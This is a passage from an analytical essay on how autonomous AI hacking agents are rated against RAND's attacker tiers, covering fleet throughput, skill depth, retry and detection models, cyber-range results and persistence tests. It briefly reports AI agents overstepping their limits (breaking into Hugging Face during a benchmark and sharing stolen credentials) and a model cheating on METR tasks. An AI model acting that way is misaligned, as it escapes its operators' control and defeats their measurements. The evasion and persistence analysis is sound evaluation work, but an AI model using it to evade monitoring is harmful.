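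The researchers also gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. It found each of them at least once, which suggests that it could carry out the attacks but had failed to recognise the openings. When the hints were vague, it often submitted minor flaws and moved on. A thousand such instances would probably report a great many minor flaws. OC3 is defined as having ten "experienced professionals", and the labour count leaves out the experience.

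Some steps also have to be done in order, so a thousand instances that all stall at the same step get no further than one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated corporate network that takes 32 sequential steps to take over, or about 20 hours for a human expert. GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, stalled at about step 11. On the same exercise, the US standards institute NIST found that Kimi K3, another downloadable model, reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

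Even without stalls, steps that must happen in order limit how much time extra instances can save. If a job takes W hours and a share s of it must be done in sequence, n instances need at least sW + (1 − s)W/n hours. If a tenth of OC3's 4,800 hours is sequential, the fleet needs at least 480 + 4.3 hours, or about 20 days, compared with 4.8 hours under the simple conversion. Ten thousand more instances would save only about four hours. Instances that work faster than people would shorten the sequential part, but adding more instances would not.

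Copies also repeat each other's work. The ten professionals made 69 valid submissions that covered 49 different flaws. Most of them found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were found by only one or two people. People with different training look in different places, which instances of one model with the same instructions are less likely to do. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the people could break into, because the people's web browsers refused to load its login page and ARTEMIS did not need a browser. ARTEMIS also struggled with graphical interfaces, so it missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten people found. Lin and colleagues did not run large numbers of identical copies, so their results can't show how much of a fleet's labour is duplicated. Duplication matters little while the invented fleet visits each target only once. It would matter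 a great deal if the operator used all 1,000 instances against one company, which is when a high labour count would look most like a high tier.

ARTEMIS's uneven record creates another problem for RAND's scheme. The classes are cumulative, so an assessor who places an agent in OC3 also credits it with every lower-tier ability. That inference is unreliable for ARTEMIS, which outscored nine professionals but missed something that eight of them could see.

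### Placing the fleet by its budget

Cost may be no firmer a measure, although RAND states its tiers' budgets in dollars. The weaker version of ARTEMIS cost $18.21 an hour and the stronger one $59, while the average American penetration tester earns about $60 an hour. The ARTEMIS figures cover only model usage fees, not the servers or the staff who watched every run.

More recent prices are lower. AISI's runs on the 32-step exercise used up to 100 million tokens each. At that length a run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI priced these runs by the token, so an hourly figure requires a guess about how long a run lasts. At ten hours, the cheapest comes to about 12 cents an hour. Here is what each class's labour would cost the fleet at three of these prices:

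| Class | RAND's budget | Labour at $59 an hour | At $18.21 | At 12 cents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC3 | Up to $1 million | $283,000 | $87,000 | $576 |
| OC4 | Up to $10 million | $11.3 million | $3.5 million | $23,000 |
| OC5 | Up to $1 billion | $340 million | $105 million | $691,000 |

The fleet's first eight days, which match OC4 by labour, therefore fall in OC5, OC4 or OC3 by cost, depending on the hourly price. At $59 an hour, they exceed OC4's budget, which is about $52 per staff hour. At 12 cents an hour, an amateur's $1,000 could buy OC3's labour, and a crime syndicate's $1 million could buy OC5's. The cheapest model is also weaker, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on AISI's exercise than a model released seven months earlier. That weakness may not matter for the simple attacks in this example.

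What counts as one instance is also uncertain. ARTEMIS is a supervisor that hands tasks to sub-agents, with nearly three running at a time on average. If each sub-agent counts as an instance, the price per instance falls from $18.21 to about $6.50. When the philosopher Toby Ord asked the testing organisation METR for its cost data, he expected a simple calculation, but METR told him it was not so easy. An operator who runs the agents on stolen computing power pays nothing for it, and would stay in OC1 indefinitely if classified by budget alone.

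If agents are placed in a tier by budget, the date and price used should therefore be stated. When prices fall, the same fleet drops to a lower tier even though its attacks are just as harmful.

### The HACCA threshold

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Ee, Rosen et al., 2026) proposes a minimum tier for autonomous attackers. It defines a HACCA as an AI system that can start and sustain whole attack operations without human supervision. Such a system needs the operational ability to keep itself running and the offensive ability to carry out multi-stage attacks on well-defended networks over weeks to years. At a minimum, it should be able to run operations equivalent to OC3, which the paper describes as ten experienced hackers spending several months and up to $1 million. Co-author Asher Brass-Gershovich is also the first author of RAND's 2026 report.

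They give two reasons for drawing the line at OC3. First, operations change in kind there, from opportunistic attacks to campaigns that last for months, combine many techniques and substantially damage well-defended targets. Their example is the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline operator. Second, operations of this size can achieve things states care about, such as high-priority espionage or attacks on critical infrastructure. Defence then becomes a matter of national security, and states have reason to build such systems themselves.

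Both reasons concern what an operation can achieve rather than how many people it involves. They justify policymakers' attention at about this level, but they don't provide a test for identifying an OC3 attacker. Severe damage is weak evidence of one, since the Pentagon's own red teams got into its networks with the simplest methods.

OC3 is also awkward to apply to AI agents because RAND includes insiders in it. A company's own office agent, with modest hacking skill and wide access to internal files, could match a disgruntled employee and so count as OC3. Ee and colleagues avoid this result by specifying ten hackers and well-defended networks, but shortening the threshold to "OC3-level" makes it ambiguous again.

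*When AI Runs the Operations*, a Just Security article that presents the report to a wider audience, raises the threshold from ten hackers with a budget of up to $1 million to "roughly tens of experienced hackers" with "at least a million dollars". In RAND's scheme, $1 million is the top of OC3, so the new wording describes OC4. The article's example also fits OC4. In the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, Chinese intelligence spent months copying the security clearance files of millions of people.

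#### Techniques that separate OC3 from OC4

An appendix to the HACCA report tries to tie the tiers to techniques. Advanced attackers, on this account, stand out by avoiding detection and keeping their access. They use tools already present on the victim's system, log in with stolen accounts and route their traffic through other people's hijacked devices. The appendix then assigns sample methods to OC3 or OC4, citing RAND. RAND's own five-point feasibility scores fit some of those assignments better than others:

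| Attack method | Class in the HACCA appendix | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Using exposed passwords and keys | OC3 and above | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting reported but not fully patched flaws | OC3 and above | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Expanding access already gained | OC3 and above | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting single unknown flaws | OC4 and above | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
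| Direct access to unknown flaws at scale | Not listed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The fourth row matters most for placing an agent. The appendix treats the discovery of a zero-day, a previously unknown flaw, as a sign of OC4, but RAND's experts gave OC3 attackers 4 out of 5 for it. An assessor following the appendix would therefore place an agent that found a single zero-day one class too high. A ready supply of zero-days separates the two classes much better, since OC3 scores 2 and OC4 scores 4. Exposed passwords are a poor sign of OC3, since even amateurs score 3. The appendix also assigns maintaining persistent access to OC4, but RAND's list of 38 methods doesn't include it, so there is no score to check this against.

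These scores date from 2024, and RAND warned that some might change substantially. Just Security's article reports that in February 2026 OpenAI gave its model 5.3-Codex a "High" rating for cybersecurity. The rating means a model can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. A technique indicates an attacker's tier only while few attackers can use it. Once anyone can rent a model that finds zero-days, an attacker's discovery of one reveals which model the attacker used but very little about the attacker's staff or money.

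Even an agent with every technique in the table would have only the digital part of OC4. RAND's OC4 teams also include specialists in human sources and physical operations, backed by state resources such as legal cover. In the 2026 version of the scheme, 16 of the 44 attack methods involve human intelligence, such as bribery and planted job candidates, or physical access to equipment. The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat. An agent could attempt some of this through messages and payments, but more software hours would not give it immunity from prosecution or a person inside the building. A state-operated agent can draw on the state's resources, but the operator then supplies that part of the tier.

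#### Three meanings of "equivalent"

Whether the invented fleet meets the HACCA threshold's minimum depends on what "OC3-equivalent" compares. It could refer to inputs, methods or results.

If it refers to inputs, the fleet qualifies after 4.8 hours, and so would any large enough group of weak agents. This reading also gives more efficient agents a lower tier. An agent that needed only 100 hours to do what takes ten professionals three months would be much more dangerous, but its hours and its cost, about $1,800 at ARTEMIS's lower price, would both place it in OC2.

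If agents are classified by their methods, the fleet goes back to OC1, however long it runs. The efficient agent is placed correctly, but only if someone has seen it use its advanced techniques. Observed methods show only the minimum an attacker can do, as the Defense Science Board warned about human attackers.

Results are harder to apply, because the assessor has to decide which results count. Suppose the fleet breaks into one in a thousand of its targets, which comes to 192 organisations after eight days. If one person with a script could break into the same 192 organisations, the fleet's results are still OC1. The fleet looks far stronger than OC3 when compared with ten professionals working by hand, who would need ten years to make as many hour-long attempts, but professionals use scripts to attack long lists of targets. The rating changes only if the instances do something inside each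 network that a script can't, such as working out which files are valuable and how to reach them.

The results reading fits the HACCA report best, provided that the result is serious and achieved against a single well-defended target. Both of the report's reasons for choosing OC3 concern consequences, and its definition requires attacks on well-defended networks. The test is then whether the system can do to such a target what would take ten professionals, with their usual tools, several months and up to $1 million. The invented fleet fails this test. Existing exercises can't yet show that an agent passes it. AISI's network has no active defenders and takes one expert about 20 hours, whereas three months is 480 working hours for each member of an OC3 team.

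## Measuring skill and number of attempts separately

The hypothetical fleet of 1,000 instances ranked high by labour and low by method because a single grade had to cover both depth of skill and throughput. An assessor can avoid this by recording the two separately, since neither can be inferred from the other. For example, an agent might take over a 32-step test network in three runs out of ten, while its operator can pay for 500 runs a day. The assessor should also record, alongside depth of skill, how many tries the agent's hardest success took and what help it had.

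Enough attempts can sometimes make up for a lack of skill. Whether they do depends mostly on how similar the attempts are and on what the defender notices.

### What extra tries can achieve

If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate per try. An agent with a success rate of 0.001 therefore has a 95% chance of getting in at least once in 3,000 tries, but evaluators who tested it ten times would almost always see it fail every time and record it as incapable.

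However, copies of one model share its limits. Suppose the model cannot succeed against 80% of targets no matter how often it tries, and p is 0.005 for the other 20%. The average p over all targets is still 0.001. But against a target picked at random, the chance that at least one of 3,000 tries succeeds is only 20%, and three million tries would not raise that chance.

Defenders may also notice the attempts. Suppose each try has a 0.001 probability of succeeding and a 0.01 probability of getting the attacker caught, which ends the operation. The probability that the attacker succeeds before being caught is then 0.001/(0.001 + 0.01), or about 9%. One or the other happens after about 90 tries on average, so most of the planned 3,000 never happen.

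| Tries | All tries independent | 80% of targets out of reach | Detection ends the operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 7.9% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 20% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 20% | 9% |

Ten tries are too few to tell these three situations apart, so an assessor who extrapolates a success rate from a short test to a fleet is guessing which column applies. Running each task many times helps. If an agent solves some tasks often and others never, its copies share limits, and the second column is the better guide regardless of why they fail together.

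Failed tests also need careful interpretation, because ten failures in a row are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 26%. Ruling out a success rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 straight failures. That many runs of AISI's 32-step exercise would cost $255,000 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, at $85 each, but only about $3,600 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Evaluators usually stop at about ten runs, which is too few to rule out success by someone who can afford thousands.

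The 9% figure also depends on what the attacker loses when an instance is detected. If the defender only blocks that instance, another can start over, and ten such attempts raise the chance of success from 9% to about 61%. If the defender also fixes the flaw and resets the stolen passwords, the other instances can't use them either. A record of a detected operation should therefore include whether the response affected all the instances or only one.

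### One chosen target or ten thousand mixed ones

Suppose 1% of the 10,000 targets on a list are weak, and an agent gets into a weak target half the time and never gets into a strong one. A single pass through the list gives its operator about 50 victims. If the operator instead wants one particular company and that company is strong, the chance of success is zero no matter how many times the agent tries.

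The agent is equally skilled in both cases. Its depth entry should record that it breaks into weak targets about half the time, and the 50 victims belong under throughput. News reports of a campaign usually give the number of victims but not the number of failures, which is 9,950 here. This omission makes this kind of agent look much more skilled than it is.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, model an attacker who is technically sophisticated but short of labour, and who wants the largest total profit from many different victims. Such attackers used to have to choose between spending months on a few valuable targets and running the same crude tool against thousands. Zhuo and colleagues argue that agents let them attack thousands of targets while fitting each attack to the target's own systems. Small firms with odd, badly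 maintained software, which were previously safe because nobody would spend a month on them, would lose that protection.

The argument depends on the cost per victim. If each attempt on the list cost as much as a full run of AISI's exercise, each of the 50 victims would cost about $240 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $17,000 with Opus. Many extortionists would pay $240 per victim, but few would pay $17,000. The real costs are probably lower, because short attempts on weak targets should need fewer tokens than a 32-step takeover.

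Zhuo and colleagues conclude that failures "do not meaningfully constrain" this attacker. This follows from their assumption that the attacker doesn't care who the victims are. A spy who needs one ministry's files gains nothing by breaching 50 dental practices. For the spy, many attempts can substitute for skill only if the ministry has a weak point somewhere.

### Lohn's model of layered defences

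Most organisations have several defences, and an attacker may have to get past all of them. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2025) works out how much the number of attempts matters in that case. He notes that the copies of a worm or botnet usually all fail or all succeed against a given target, because they all use the same technique. AI agents might be inventive enough for each attempt to differ. Lohn assumes that they are, and asks how many more defences would offset that variety.

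In the simplest version, a target has k defences, each fails with probability q, and an attack succeeds only if all of them fail in the same attempt. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − qᵏ)ⁿ. When qᵏ is small, an attacker who wants an overall chance L of success needs about L/qᵏ attempts, so each added defence multiplies the number of attempts needed by 1/q. In Lohn's example, ten poor defences that each fail 43% of the time still keep the chance that five attackers breach the target to one in a thousand. By his formula, keeping the same odds against five million attackers takes 27 such defences, which is less than three times as many defences for a million times as many attackers.

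This result holds only if the defences fail independently, which is an optimistic assumption. A stolen administrator's password can get an attacker past several of them at once, so a company with ten security products on its network may have only three or four effective barriers. Some exposed services have few barriers at all. As long as the chance of breaching a single barrier is small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts, so making more attempts helps an attacker far more there than against a layered target.

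In Lohn's second version, each defence delays the attacker for a time τ, during which the defender detects attackers at a rate λ. An attack gets past all k defences undetected with probability e^(−λτk). If AI speeds up both sides by the same factor, each attack is as likely to succeed as before, but attackers can attempt more attacks per week.

An increase in the attackers' relative speed hurts the defender much more. With λτ = 1 and 20 defences, a million attacks have about a 0.2% chance of producing a breach. If attackers become twice as fast relative to the defender, λτ falls to 0.5 and a breach is practically certain. The defender would need 40 defences to restore the original odds. Lohn notes that attackers often move slowly on purpose to avoid setting off alerts, so an operator may not be able to use the top speed its fleet reaches in a test.

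#### Attackers that keep what they gain

In the third version, attackers learn, so a defence that an attacker has broken stays broken for that attacker's later attempts. The average number of attempts is then k(1 − q)/q, where k is the number of defences and q is the probability that each one fails. For two defences that each fail 2% of the time, Lohn gets 98 attempts. Without learning, the attacker has to beat both in the same attempt, which takes 1/0.02², or 2,500, attempts on average.

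Throughput can most clearly replace depth when an agent saves its progress. An agent that would almost never complete a whole attack in one run can then complete it one piece at a time. Copies of an agent can also share progress with each other, as OpenAI's agents did when they posted credentials on their improvised message board. A depth entry should therefore record whether each run started from nothing or could use what earlier runs had found.

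Learning takes repeated attempts, though, and each gives the defender another chance to notice. Lohn's example has 100,000 separate attackers facing 15 defences, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break, with a 5% chance of detection per attempt. The chance that any attacker gets through all 15 defences undetected is below 5%. Doubling the number of defences, the attempts needed to break each one, or the detection rate cuts that chance to roughly one in a hundred million.

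In this version, the defence needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attackers. Lohn's rule of thumb is that a defence is viable if kd/q − ln(A) exceeds 1, and in practice by more than a little, where d is the chance of detection per attempt and A is the number of attackers. The ln(A) term is 11.5 for a hundred thousand attackers and 13.8 for a million. Ten times as many instances should therefore barely change an assessor's placement against a target with many layers and good monitoring.

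Two of Lohn's simplifications matter for fleets. He assumes that attackers don't share information, since defenders might be listening, but instances run by the same operator have good reason to share. He also leaves out the benefit to the defender when a repair prompted by one attacker locks out others who relied on the same flaw. These simplifications bias his results in opposite directions, and Lohn doesn't estimate the size of either effect. His results are best read as showing which quantities matter, and he presents them as a starting point for debate rather than a forecast.

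### How deep current agents go

For the best models, results from 2026 no longer support the assumption, made in much of the discussion of fleets, that agents have limited skill and make up for it with numbers. That assumption described most models fairly in 2025.

AISI tests depth with two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must attack from start to finish. "The Last Ones" is the 32-step corporate network on which GLM-5.2 stalled at about step 11. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The institute's paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It does not cover Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which has attracted the most attention since then. Anthropic gave that model only to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking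 ability.

Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that in April, Mythos Preview completed the whole chain of The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to finish, in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* confirms that Mythos Preview had completed both ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, by the time AISI published new figures on 13 May. The May counts for The Last Ones come from Tech Jacks Solutions, which could not open AISI's page and advises readers to check the numbers against it. The Cooling Tower counts appear in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public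 evidence.

| Model and date of result | The Last Ones, full completions | Cooling Tower, full completions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | – |
| Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

These results concern depth, because even three completions show an ability that GLM-5.2 did not have. Three full runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps implied by the April average, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps each, a little over halfway.

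The changes between April and May are harder to interpret. With ten attempts, 3 successes are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, and 6 successes with a rate from 26% to 88%. According to Epoch AI, evaluators had also tested two versions of Mythos Preview under one name, an early checkpoint and the stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners. Mythos Preview's improvement from 3 to 6 successes may be due to the newer version, chance, or both. GPT-5.5's results need no such explanation because 2 and 3 out of 10 are practically the same. According to NIST, the best American models average 28.5 steps on this exercise, so the May scores are best treated as a minimum for what current models can do.

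Completion rates can also change quickly without much change in skill. If each of the 32 steps succeeded independently, raising the agent's success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double its completion rate from 30% to 60%. An assessor who records only full completions will therefore see sudden jumps, while the average number of steps completed rises more steadily.

#### Tries hidden inside a single attempt

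One recorded attempt on these ranges may contain hundreds of smaller tries, because an agent can fail at a step, try something else and carry on within its budget of 100 million tokens.

AISI's paper found that performance rises log-linearly with computing power, with no plateau in the range it tested. Each tenfold increase in tokens therefore adds about the same number of steps, so an operator can pay for more steps, but each one costs much more than the last. However, Epoch AI notes that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, stopped improving well before it reached 10 million tokens. Extra tries within a run help only if the model is good enough to learn from failed ones.

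Because the ranges have no active defenders, they also make retrying easier than it would be in a real network. AISI measured the security alerts that agents triggered but did not count them in the overall scores. It did not set up the network's security software to block attacks, according to a list of limitations from the paper that a commenter quoted under dgavey's *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* on the forum Hacker News. The agents begin with access to the network. Quinn reported for the news site Digit that AISI could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

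The ranges provide information about the first two columns of the earlier table and almost none about the third. An agent that sets off an alert every tenth step might never complete all 32 steps against a staffed security team. AISI already has the alert counts, and publishing them beside the completion rates would help classification more than another ten runs would.

AISI also gives models 95 narrower tasks at four levels of difficulty. Digital Watch reports that on the expert level, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Opus 4.7 48.6%. Each score is the average success rate of a single try, so it is also evidence of depth, but it doesn't show whether a model can combine these isolated skills over a long operation.

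In a separate, more realistic AISI experiment, a frontier model found a misconfiguration that would let an ordinary user reach other people's workloads and data. Exploiting it meant chaining five independent steps. AISI's engineers found the path understandable but unintuitive, and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The model used less than £150 of tokens, which is too little to pay for thousands of long failed runs, so the result mainly shows depth of skill.

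### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI's review, published in June, separates two skills that announcements tend to treat as one. Discovery means finding a weakness in software. Exploit development means working out how to use a known weakness to make the software do something its owner has forbidden. A successful attack through a previously unknown weakness needs both, but the quality of the evidence that Mythos Preview advanced each skill differs greatly.

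For exploit development, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Several of the benchmarks are good measures of depth. ExploitBench, for example, uses 41 real flaws in a browser component and scores how far an agent gets through a sequence of 16 capabilities, the last of which is running arbitrary code. Irregular's CyScenarioBench counts only operations that an agent completes from start to finish on a single try. Mythos 5, the successor Anthropic released in June, completed 36.7% of those runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none.

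Other scores in the index also allow repeated tries. OpenAI counts a success on its own cyber ranges if any of 16 runs succeeds, and Anthropic allows eight tries at each item in its test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency. If the runs were independent, a 50% score with 16 tries would mean a success rate of only about 4% per try. Zhang's complaint about undefined numbers of attempts applies here. An assessor should convert such scores to single-try rates where possible, or at least write the number of tries next to them.

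Some tasks in ExploitGym, the benchmark that OpenAI's agents were trying to pass when they broke into Hugging Face, cannot be solved with any number of attempts. The benchmark has 898 known flaws, and its creators estimate that only 60–70% of them allow an attacker to run arbitrary code under the test's default settings. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as a perfect score. A fleet of agents could work on the remaining third for a year and still fail, because those flaws don't allow arbitrary code execution under those settings.

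#### When a count of discoveries measures spending

The most striking evidence on discovery is the rise in publicly recorded software flaws after Anthropic let selected companies check their own software with Mythos Preview, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

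Epoch AI does not accept this as proof of a leap in skill. Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in model credits, and earlier models might have found the same flaws with the same budget. The security startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily audited program that other AI tools had already checked. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model went deeper than those tools.

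The surge in recorded flaws is therefore evidence of many attempts, but not necessarily of skill. The same is true of the security company Palo Alto Networks' claim that frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare also reported that Mythos Preview could chain several minor bugs into a serious exploit. This is much better evidence of skill, because a longer list of minor bugs would not have produced that exploit. Epoch AI concludes that the model is very capable at discovery, perhaps comparable to an elite researcher, but that earlier models were already very good. Mythos Preview's practical advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

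The difference between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them has already caused confusion in Washington. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Finley (2026), in the Associated Press report *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, cites a more careful account from an unnamed official, who said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. If the official is right, the exercise showed that Mythos could quickly find vulnerabilities in very sensitive systems, and a depth entry that listed "classified systems" as broken would overstate the result.

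### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to get into systems at Anthropic, a company that expects skilled attackers. Cathedral, founded by four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, was working under Anthropic's programme for outside security researchers. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software for tasks such as sales, human resources and IT. They reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

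Anthropic confirms the access but disputes its significance. It says Cathedral reached a limited set of business systems and never reached customer conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and staff cut off the access the same day. The company also accuses Cathedral of overstating the national security implications and not disclosing all of its testing. Cathedral replies that it kept its data access to the absolute minimum.

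More important for measuring skill, Anthropic said Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, then turned to the commercial tools. This statement appears in 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Washington Post*'s reporting. If it is right, the "under 12 hours" describes the successful route and may leave out days of failure on a harder one.

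A company of Anthropic's size is a collection of targets, even though it resembles the single chosen target in the earlier example. Its own software was apparently among the harder targets to break into, and some of its suppliers' products were among the easier ones. An attacker who can try many entrances needs only enough skill to get through the weakest one that leads somewhere useful. In this case, many attempts could have made up for a lack of skill even against a named victim, as long as the operator would settle for salary data and Slack messages instead of model weights.

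It is unclear whether it did so. Neither company has published the number of instances, the number of attempts or the division of work between Cathedral's staff and its agents. A person may well have decided to switch to third-party tools. The suppliers and the flaws are also unnamed, so outsiders can't judge how difficult the exploits were. A previously unknown flaw that took several steps to exploit would suggest depth, while an exposed password would suggest little more than a thorough search. Until those details appear, the depth entry should list the agents' entry into business software through unspecified flaws alongside the failed attempts on Anthropic's own software, and the throughput entry should stay blank.

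Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the *Post*'s invitation. He considered the findings significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but he said connected third-party applications are a risk for companies in general. A senior Trump administration official worried that if a few people at a new startup could do this, foreign competitors could not be far behind. That worry is reasonable for business software of the kind Cathedral entered, but less well supported for the model weights, which the agents did not reach.

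## Measuring how long an agent can keep going

Neither depth of skill nor throughput measures how long an agent can keep operating. RAND expects an OC3 operation to last several months, but an agent might break into a network in an afternoon and then lose its access, notes or funding. An unattended operation needs four things, and an agent can have any of them without the others. People who discuss autonomous attackers often address endurance by pointing out that software doesn't get tired, which covers only one of the four.

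### Four parts of persistence

Evaluators could test the four properties separately on an isolated network. The pass marks below are matters of judgement, so evaluators should set them before the first run.

| Property | Test | Pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working without rest | Give the agent a steady supply of short, unrelated jobs for 30 days | Its success rate in the last week is within five percentage points of the first week's, and nobody had to restart it |
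| Keeping a goal and memory | Set a single 30-day task, with a rule and a fact on day one that matter only at the end | It follows the rule and uses the fact in nine runs out of ten |
| Recovering from errors | Repeat a task while cancelling passwords, crashing tools and corrupting the agent's notes | It finishes at least 80% as often as in undisturbed runs, without help |
| Surviving losses | Remove instances, accounts and servers at a known rate | As many instances are working at the end as at the start, still on the original goal |

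Working without rest is weak evidence of a strong attacker, because an ordinary web server does it for years. It is also expensive. At the lower ARTEMIS price of $18.21 an hour, running one instance continuously costs about $13,000 a month, more than the budget RAND assigns to an entire OC2 operation.

Memory is harder to measure. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so an agent on a long job has to summarise its work or keep notes, and it may lose something each time. An agent that handles 30 days of unrelated jobs perfectly could still forget, on day 20 of one long job, which machine its operator told it to leave alone. A fleet's memory can also outlast any one instance, as it did when OpenAI's agents left credentials for one another on their message board, so evaluators should test the fleet as well as the single agent.

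An agent that repeats the same failed command for a week is running continuously but not recovering from its error. The corrupted notes are probably the hardest part of the recovery test, because the agent has to recognize that its own records are wrong.

Survival depends partly on where the agent runs. An agent that uses a commercial model can lose every instance at once if the provider closes the account.

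### What a time horizon measures

The figure that people most often cite as evidence of endurance is the time horizon, which is really a measure of difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to complete well-specified tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the agent's chance of success at a task that takes a person time t is

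P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, had a 50% horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes and an 80% horizon of 55 minutes. Those two points imply a β of about 0.7. On the same curve, the model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 35 seconds or less. This is a rough estimate, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would require many more very short tasks to measure. High reliability matters for intrusions because a failed step can expose the whole operation.

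An agent's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a model with a 40-hour horizon may never have worked for 40 hours. Many short jobs also don't add up to a long one. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. By that rule, the hypothetical fleet that spends an hour on each of 192,000 targets has shown only that it can do one-hour tasks.

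METR's staff also restart runs when the test infrastructure breaks. An unattended agent would have to restart itself, so even a very long time horizon is no evidence of whether it could keep itself running.

A campaign's length can have little to do with its difficulty. The HACCA report puts the average time between an intruder's first access and the theft of data at about three days, but the SolarWinds espionage operation lasted roughly nine to 15 months. Much of a long campaign is preparation, waiting and staying unnoticed, so an agent with a short horizon could manage one as a series of small tasks, as long as it kept its notes and access. But an agent with a one-month horizon could easily fail at a three-month campaign. If the campaign consisted of three month-long tasks, each with a 50% chance of success, the agent would complete all three only one time in eight.

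### The latest figures

On 20 November 2026, METR updated its chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

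Models did worse on tasks whose answers couldn't be checked automatically. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A long covert operation involves many unverifiable decisions, such as when to stay quiet and which files are worth the risk of copying.

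The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it was using then. When METR (2026) introduced that task set in January, it had already conceded that the set contained relatively few tasks the newest models couldn't do.

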